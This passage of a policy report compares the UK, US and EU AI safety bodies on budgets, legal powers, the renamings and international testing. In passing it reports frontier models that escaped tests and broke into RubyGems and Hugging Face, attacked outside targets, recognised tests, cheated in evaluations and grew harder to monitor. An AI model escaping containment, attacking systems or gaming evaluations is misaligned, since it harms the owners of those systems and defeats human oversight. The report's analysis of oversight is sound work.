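| Early budget | £100 million ($135 million) | €46.5 million ($55 million) |
| Pay | Above normal civil service rates | $55,000 to $120,000 in job adverts, lightly taxed |
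| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs | EU citizens |

Most of these figures come from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the newer European numbers to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Other counts are close to hers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. A few days later, India Today's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

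The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported in May 2024 that the Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it started work that June. It had about 125 in autumn 2025 and passed 140 only in 2026. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

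The US centre has no enforcement powers either, and it runs on $10 million a year, with no permanent director and staff on federal pay scales. Staying advisory therefore does not by itself bring an institute money or people. The centre has still done serious technical work, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British and the draft guidance on uplift studies.

The UK institute has published the most. It produces research papers, has tested more than 30 models, and maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. The method might be a single prompt or an agent with access to a web browser. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run old tasks on a new model, or give an old model better tools, without rewriting the test. Several other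 national institutes use Inspect, as do the research groups METR and Epoch AI. Using the same software makes it easier for testers to repeat each other's work, which matters in a field with few settled methods.

The EU AI Office's best-known publications are about the rules: a code of practice, guidelines, and a template for describing training data. This is partly to be expected, since the office has to tell companies how to obey a law. It may also have results it cannot publish, so counting its papers could underrate its work.

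### Do legal powers explain the gap?

The people Transformer interviewed mostly blamed other things. The office pays well by European standards but far less than AI companies do, and its pay scales leave little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Hiring takes months, and some applicants take other jobs while they wait. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's specialists, and many of the Europeans who qualify would rather live in London or Paris than Brussels. Applications for the role of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the office was still looking for someone in autumn 2025. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

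Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, told Transformer that the institute's founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The difference in budgets seems to explain most of the difference in technical staff. The UK institute started with about 2.5 times as much money as the EU AI Office (135/55), and it now has about 2.5 times as many technical staff (100/40). The comparison is rough, since the budgets cover different periods and the office spends some of its money on things other than testing. Headcount also doesn't measure how good the staff are. But if enforcement powers strongly deterred researchers, the office should have fewer technical staff for its money than the UK institute, and it doesn't seem to.

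Founding dates don't explain much either. The Commission established the office on 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026), less than three months after Britain announced its institute. The British institute did have a head start, because it inherited a research team from the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The hiring trouble began well before the office could enforce anything, which also counts against the claim. Applicants knew the powers were coming, though, and some may have stayed away for that reason. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. But Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the UK institute to the office, which also recruited Simon Möller from Google.

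Legal powers may weaken technical work indirectly by adding duties that take money away from testing. The EU's AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and the money it spends on lawyers to handle them could have paid for testers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, suggested to Transformer that many staff at the British institute could focus entirely on advanced models because they were not part of a regulatory system. The British government could easily cause the same problem if it gave its institute new duties without more money.

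The next year should give better evidence. The case for staying advisory will be much stronger if researchers leave the safety unit and cite its new enforcement work as the reason. It would be even weaker than it is now if the EU relaxed its pay and citizenship rules and good researchers then joined.

### How the EU's powers work

The EU AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office:

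1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. A company that refuses, or gives inaccurate answers, risks a fine.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with the act or reduce a risk. It can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
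4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days before that date, postponed the act's main requirements for high-risk uses of AI. According to the law firm WSGR, the amendment did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This is a large exception, but it probably matters little for the most dangerous models because frontier developers replace their models so often.

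The code of practice gives developers a ready-made way to show that they comply with the act. Twenty-seven companies had signed by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. Britain's testing agreements are more fully voluntary, because a developer that declines to work with the UK institute has no equivalent duty.

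### What the office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received letters, and calls the letters a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

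The office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins by their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

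This is a modest advantage over a purely advisory body. The UK institute can also tell a company that its documents are inadequate, but it cannot then make a request backed by a fine. Nobody outside the Commission knows yet whether the answers were better.

The office's experience with the code's signatories shows the limits of relying on commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both committed, through the code, to report cyber incidents and reassess their risks after serious ones. Yet the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission had no power at the time to punish the breach. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's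 blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine for a general-purpose model. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. In November, campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders urging them to follow the information requests with the stronger powers.

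One legal obstacle is that the models that broke into other companies' systems were still in testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models at that stage. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. A power to withdraw a model from sale is also of little use when the model isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, added that a company could say it had shut the model down and was using a different one.

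### What legal procedure costs

A body that can punish companies has to follow fair procedures, which take time. The Commission's procedural rules came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after its powers did. They let a company respond in writing to preliminary findings and see the file against it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also protect confidential information and set limitation periods. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked for stronger rights of defence, better security for models under examination and more legal certainty.

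Legal procedure can also make a test harder to change once it has begun. Under its rules, the European Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it demands. Suppose a tester discovers partway through a test that she needs a record of the model's reasoning. At the UK institute, she can ask the developer for it the same day, and the developer can agree. At the Commission, she may first have to check whether the original demand covered it, and a lawyer may advise her not to change the method during the test.

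Evidence for a court also has to be more precise than evidence for a warning. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 per cent of test runs. An adviser who wants to warn the developer only needs to see it happen once, and 29 runs give a 95 per cent chance of that:

1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.95

Now suppose that a rule limits how often a model may do this, and a regulator has to show that the true rate is within 3 percentage points of its estimate, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of runs it needs is about:

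1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² = 384

That is 13 times as many runs. The extra runs may not matter much if a computer does them overnight, but they could add months if each one requires a volunteer to attempt a laboratory task with the model's help.

The EU's record so far fits the complaint about speed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in late November the Commission was still gathering information about that summer's incidents. The outside researchers OpenAI invited needed only six days of access for their report. But the Commission's rules on fines can't explain much of this delay, because it hasn't announced any proceedings that could lead to a fine. Voss blamed working methods unsuited to such fast changes. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times blamed shortages of staff and money, along with fears about Europe's competitiveness. The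 full effect of legal procedure won't be clear until the Commission tries to punish someone.

A regulator could avoid some of that delay by running quick, exploratory tests first and saving slower, more rigorous ones for cases in which it means to act. It also would not have to wait for a complete case in an emergency. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that a company's right to be heard before a measure does not apply in emergencies, and the draft procedural rules provided for interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission would still have to defend its decision afterwards. That is slower than a private warning, but it gives the company published rules and a clear way to object, which Anthropic lacked in June.

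### What a right of access could add

Legal powers could also improve testing. The draft procedural rules would have let the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure it runs on, according to the law firm CMS. In 2023, companies refused to give Britain their weights.

Access to a model's weights would let testers do things they cannot do by sending it questions. They could retrain a copy to remove its refusals, which would show what a criminal might get from a stolen copy. They could also study the network's internal activity for signs that the model recognises a test, as an agent at the UK institute already has. This is a serious answer to the argument that evaluation science is too young for legal powers, since better access is one thing the science needs.

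Using such access safely is difficult. A regulator that stored a frontier model's weights would become a target for intelligence services, so the industry's worry about security has some basis, although testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines. Testers would also need the skill to find problems, and the European safety unit has about 40 people to cover dozens of companies.

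The law also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, which might give it access to people it could never hire. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes the draft regulation's requirements for independence and open selection. These requirements make the results more credible, but would probably rule out some of the best-qualified people, who often have ties to the developers.

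People who work with developers can now also report violations to the office confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A purely technical body might lack this source of information. A small team could learn from an engineer's tip which of a company's hundreds of tests to ask about.

So far the British have gained more access to AI systems by asking, including to Anthropic's unreleased systems in 2025, than the Europeans have publicly obtained by law. In 2026, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which cannot fine developers under the AI Act. That fits the idea that companies prefer to give access to bodies that cannot punish them. It may equally reflect the model's purpose, since a cybersecurity agency is an obvious place to send a model that finds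 security flaws.

The first compulsory evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would be a much better test of whether legal powers make evaluations more thorough. If the AI Office gets the model's weights within weeks and finds a danger that both the developer and the UK institute had missed, the case for such powers will be strong. If it spends months arguing over the terms of access to a model that the developer has already replaced, Britain would do better to spend its money on hiring more testers rather than on enforcement.

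## Political control and international cooperation after the 2025 renamings

In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed their AI safety institute and changed its priorities. Neither needed its legislature's approval, because no statute defined the institute's purpose. Both institutes kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the cuts were mostly to work on other subjects, such as bias. But a minister who can drop work on bias in a speech could drop other work the same way, and giving the institutes enforcement powers would not necessarily prevent that.

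### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

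In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as discrimination. He also argued that security would help growth because businesses would only use AI if they could trust it. He said every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, but promised that the testing was "not a barrier to market access".

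Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would no longer cover bias and free speech, but that Kyle insisted its work "won't change". Both can be true only if the institute had been doing little on those subjects. Ian Hogarth, its chair, came close to saying this when he described its focus as security "from the start". But the institute's founding document had listed bias among the effects on society it meant to study, so the government was narrowing the remit, even if few researchers had to change projects.

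In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) answered that other officials would deal with bias. He pointed to his department's work on AI assurance and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, but did not say that either would test frontier models before release. The department lasted another 17 months, until Andy Burnham's government divided its functions among other departments in July 2026. The list of transfers in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* does not mention the bias work.

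Some research on wider harms survived the renaming. In December 2025 the institute's researchers published a study in *Science* of how well chatbots can change people's political opinions, though they had probably begun it before the name changed. The first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 a project, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* includes human oversight and control of advanced systems among its subjects. Kyle's version of security was also fairly broad, as he had said in Munich that losing control of such systems would be "catastrophic".

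Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, sees a larger loss. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. The new wording could shift attention away from developers, since researchers who study resilience tend to ask how well society copes with a harm rather than which product caused it. The change in wording is weak evidence that the research has changed, but it may affect later research, because people decide whether to apply for a job or a grant partly based on what the institute says it wants.

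### The American renamings

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was much more hostile to regulation than Kyle had been. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

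Lutnick told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and track how widely other countries adopted foreign AI. It would also work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office that restricted Claude Fable 5 a year later. Although the centre has had this enforcement office as a close partner since 2025, three more companies signed testing agreements with the centre in May 2026. This is mild evidence against the idea that companies avoid testers with links to enforcement, but few of them could have foreseen how Lutnick would use export controls that June.

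Rachovitsa reports that NIST, the centre's parent agency, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, though Lutnick did not publish a list of subjects to drop. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

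The centre's work since then mostly supports this. In February 2025 it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the agreement outlasted two changes to the centre's name. Their first joint test, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67 per cent. The models often recognised that a question had dangerous uses and answered it anyway. They were no more willing to answer when the benefits were high and the risks low, although the researchers had expected them to be.

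That result is useful for safety, regardless of the centre's name. But the first test came 20 months after the agreement, which is slow in this field. Turnover in the centre's leadership is unlikely to have helped it. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director resigned in July 2026 after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

The second renaming followed an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the White House justified the change by saying the new term better captured the technology's promise. By late October the centre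 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

This time the work stayed almost the same. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still omits loss of human control, even though AI agents broke out of their test environments several times in the summer of 2026. But the centre's researchers have written about agents that cheat in evaluations, so they seem to read their mandate broadly.

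The new name is a nuisance for a body that writes standards. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order applies the term to everything federal law already counts as AI, including simple systems. A foreign tester who reads NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" could easily think it concerns a future system.

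### Sharper focus or lost remit?

Defenders of the renamings think ministers will protect a body that deals with weapons and crime, and that defence and intelligence partners will share expertise with it that they would not give to a general research group. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took the American centre's survival as a sign of bipartisan support. This is plausible, because Trump had rescinded the Biden order on AI and could have closed the institute too.

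The evidence on whether the new names affected funding is mixed. The UK institute has a far larger budget than the US centre, but British ministers had promised to maintain its funding well before Kyle renamed it. The new name may have helped the US centre survive, but it has not brought the centre a large budget.

The claim about classified expertise is stronger. Testing whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work requires help from people who study nerve agents, and in Britain many of them work for the Ministry of Defence. The institute could have worked with them under its old name, but a minister's public backing probably makes that easier to arrange.

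Critics disagree about what went wrong. Carvao (2025) wrote in July that the American change marked a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Rachovitsa objects that a government which concentrates on "demonstrable" risks will never demonstrate the others, because nobody will study them. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to one group of people does no dramatic harm to any of them, so only a deliberate study of many conversations would reveal the bias.

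Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, did not mention bias in her statement on the British renaming. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the military use of frontier models, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems for use before they were ready. Frontier models have security flaws of their own, and an enemy might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. Khlaaf argued that these flaws are hard to patch and that the people who evaluate them must be insulated from partnerships with industry.

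The government had given her an example on the day of the renaming, when Kyle's department announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services and the economy. A different unit handled the agreement, so the institute was not doing business with Anthropic. But the unit and the institute both answered to a minister who said he wanted more such agreements.

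Kyle defended the institute by saying that its staff were scientists doing rigorous work and that partnership with companies made their tests possible. The institute later showed some independence by publishing its account of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked outside targets during a test. That does not answer Khlaaf's concern, which was about military systems. Kyle said in Munich that the institute would share its test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. If it approved a military system too easily, outsiders would struggle to find out.

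### What a statute would protect

Ministers' control over the institute has advantages. A few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry, Kyle said in Munich that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The British assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the kind of work he asked for. An elected minister has a good claim to set such priorities, and a statute with a rigid list of tasks might have slowed the institute down. But a minister could also instruct the institute to avoid a company or a risk, and the public might never hear of it.

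Burnham has brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister. In July 2026 he moved it to the Cabinet Office and set up an AI Taskforce to run the government's overall strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, would also be the taskforce's security adviser. The Institute for Government, a think tank, expected the wider reorganisation to cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

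The move may have given the institute more influence. In November, its directors wrote directly to Burnham to warn about the loss of human control, and his office published the letter the next day. A body at arm's length might have waited much longer for an answer. But how well the arrangement works depends on who is Prime Minister. A Prime Minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private, and Leung would have been in a difficult position if the taskforce had wanted to play down her own institute's warning.

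Trump's September order shows what a statute can protect. It covers websites, correspondence and other "non-statutory documents". The centre took a new name because Congress had never written the old one into law. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definition of artificial intelligence stayed the same, since only Congress can change it. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, guaranteeing that Congress will not generally adopt the new term.

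If the promised British statute had existed in 2025 and listed bias among the institute's duties, Kyle would have needed Parliament's consent to remove it. He would probably have got it, because the government had a large majority. But ministers would have had to defend the change in debate, and MPs could have asked who would test models for bias instead. Similarly, European legislators had to pass an amendment to postpone some of the AI Act's requirements in 2026, and they did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

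Even if Parliament gave the institute a statutory duty to study social harms, a minister could still leave it with too little money to do so. The American centre kept all its tasks through 2026 while it had no permanent director. A British law could address some of these problems by giving the director a fixed term, setting the budget for several years at a time, and letting the institute publish without a minister's approval. It could also require ministers to publish any instruction they give the institute. Kyle could then have issued the same order about foreign models, but a secret request to leave one company alone would have been unlawful.

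### Would enforcement powers have protected the mandate?

Enforcement powers would normally come in a statute, which would give the protection just described. The powers might add a little more protection. A regulator has open cases, published decisions and companies that rely on its rules, so a government cannot quietly abolish it or quickly change its job.

Enforcement powers would also give politicians more reason to control a safety institute. Rachovitsa quotes an American executive order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". If Congress had given the US institute the power to delay unsafe models in 2024, its new leaders in 2025 could have decided that a chatbot's answers about politics made it unsafe, and delayed the model until the company changed them. The company might have won in court, but only after losing months of sales. Without that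 power, the worst the renamed centre could do was publish a hostile evaluation, which the company could ignore.

This is a serious argument for staying advisory, and unlike the argument about candour, it does not depend on guesses about how companies' lawyers would behave. It is weaker in a country whose government can already pressure companies in other ways. Lutnick used export controls to shut down Fable 5, without giving the centre any new powers. A law that named particular dangers, required published evidence and allowed a quick appeal would have left him less discretion than those controls did, but only if he had been required to use it instead of them.

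The risk of political capture depends heavily on how legislators write the power. If a law allowed an institute to delay "unsafe" models without defining the word, officials could use it against a chatbot's opinions. A power to delay only models that give substantial help with a biological weapon would be much harder to misuse in this way. It would also be harder to use against a danger that nobody had thought of when the law passed, which is a real drawback in a field where the dangers change every few months.

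Political control matters less for an advisory institute than for a regulator. If ministers pressed an advisory institute to ignore a danger, developers would lose a warning and might release a harmful model in good faith. A regulator under the same pressure might formally approve that model, which would be worse because customers would rely on the approval.

### The international network

The renamings also affected how the institutes worked together. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and it ran three joint exercises in its first year.

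| Exercise | Models | What the testers examined | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and performance in several languages | Led it with Britain and Singapore |
| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Did not take part |
| Mid-2025 | Open and closed models | Whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud, and how well they can hack | Did not take part |

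The first exercise was mainly a trial of joint testing. Two teams can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one worded the instructions differently or allowed longer answers. Testers have to find such differences before they can compare results.

In the second, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also used AI systems to mark the answers, but people had to check the marking because it was less reliable in some languages than in others. This is a good reason for institutes to work together. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but help with it in Kiswahili, and testers in London could easily miss that while colleagues in Kenya would notice.

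The third exercise tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on leaks and fraud and Britain the work on hacking. The testers were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still new.

Rachovitsa takes the American absence from the second and third exercises as a sign that the United States had distanced itself from the network. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming it, but the other members refused. South Korea's institute director said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025, however, the members agreed on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also drops "safety". The network was still active in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul.

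The EU AI Office has belonged to the network from the start, so members need not be purely advisory. European officials took part in the tests on languages and agents. But the office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after all three exercises and the Seoul meeting. Its partners knew the powers were coming and worked with it anyway, which is some evidence that enforcement powers are compatible with cooperation. However, they have had only four months of working with a regulator that can fine companies.

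The joint exercises also involved little that a member would hesitate to share with a regulator. Anyone could download the models tested in the first two, and much of the third used public test questions. It would be harder for Britain to tell the EU AI Office about a serious flaw in an unreleased American model, because the office might open an investigation and the developer might then stop showing Britain its models. Advisory status probably makes such sharing easier, but Britain could get some of the same benefit from an agreement that limits what the office may do with a shared finding.

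So far, governments' attitudes seem to have mattered more than the legal status of their institutes. The United States stayed away from joint tests at a time when no member could fine a developer. The American centre also has orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it an awkward partner for the EU AI Office. It still cooperates in some cases, and assessed Kimi K3 with the British in July 2026. But it seems to prefer working with one close ally on a Chinese model, where both governments have an obvious interest in the results. Even that relationship did not protect British access to American models two months later.

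### The Paris declaration of November 2026

A newer agreement includes companies as well as governments. On 9 November 2026 Canada announced that it had signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and to follow common technical standards.

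The new declaration is more specific than the February 2025 Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. But the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the declaration, and Britain was not among its first signatories. Scott adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. The declaration could matter more in Canada, which has an AI safety institute. If Anthropic and OpenAI let Canadian testers examine their next models before release, and promptly tell the Canadian government when an agent breaks into someone's computer, a voluntary agreement among middle-sized countries will have achieved something. If the American government again asks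 the companies to wait, Canada will have no more recourse than Britain had in September.
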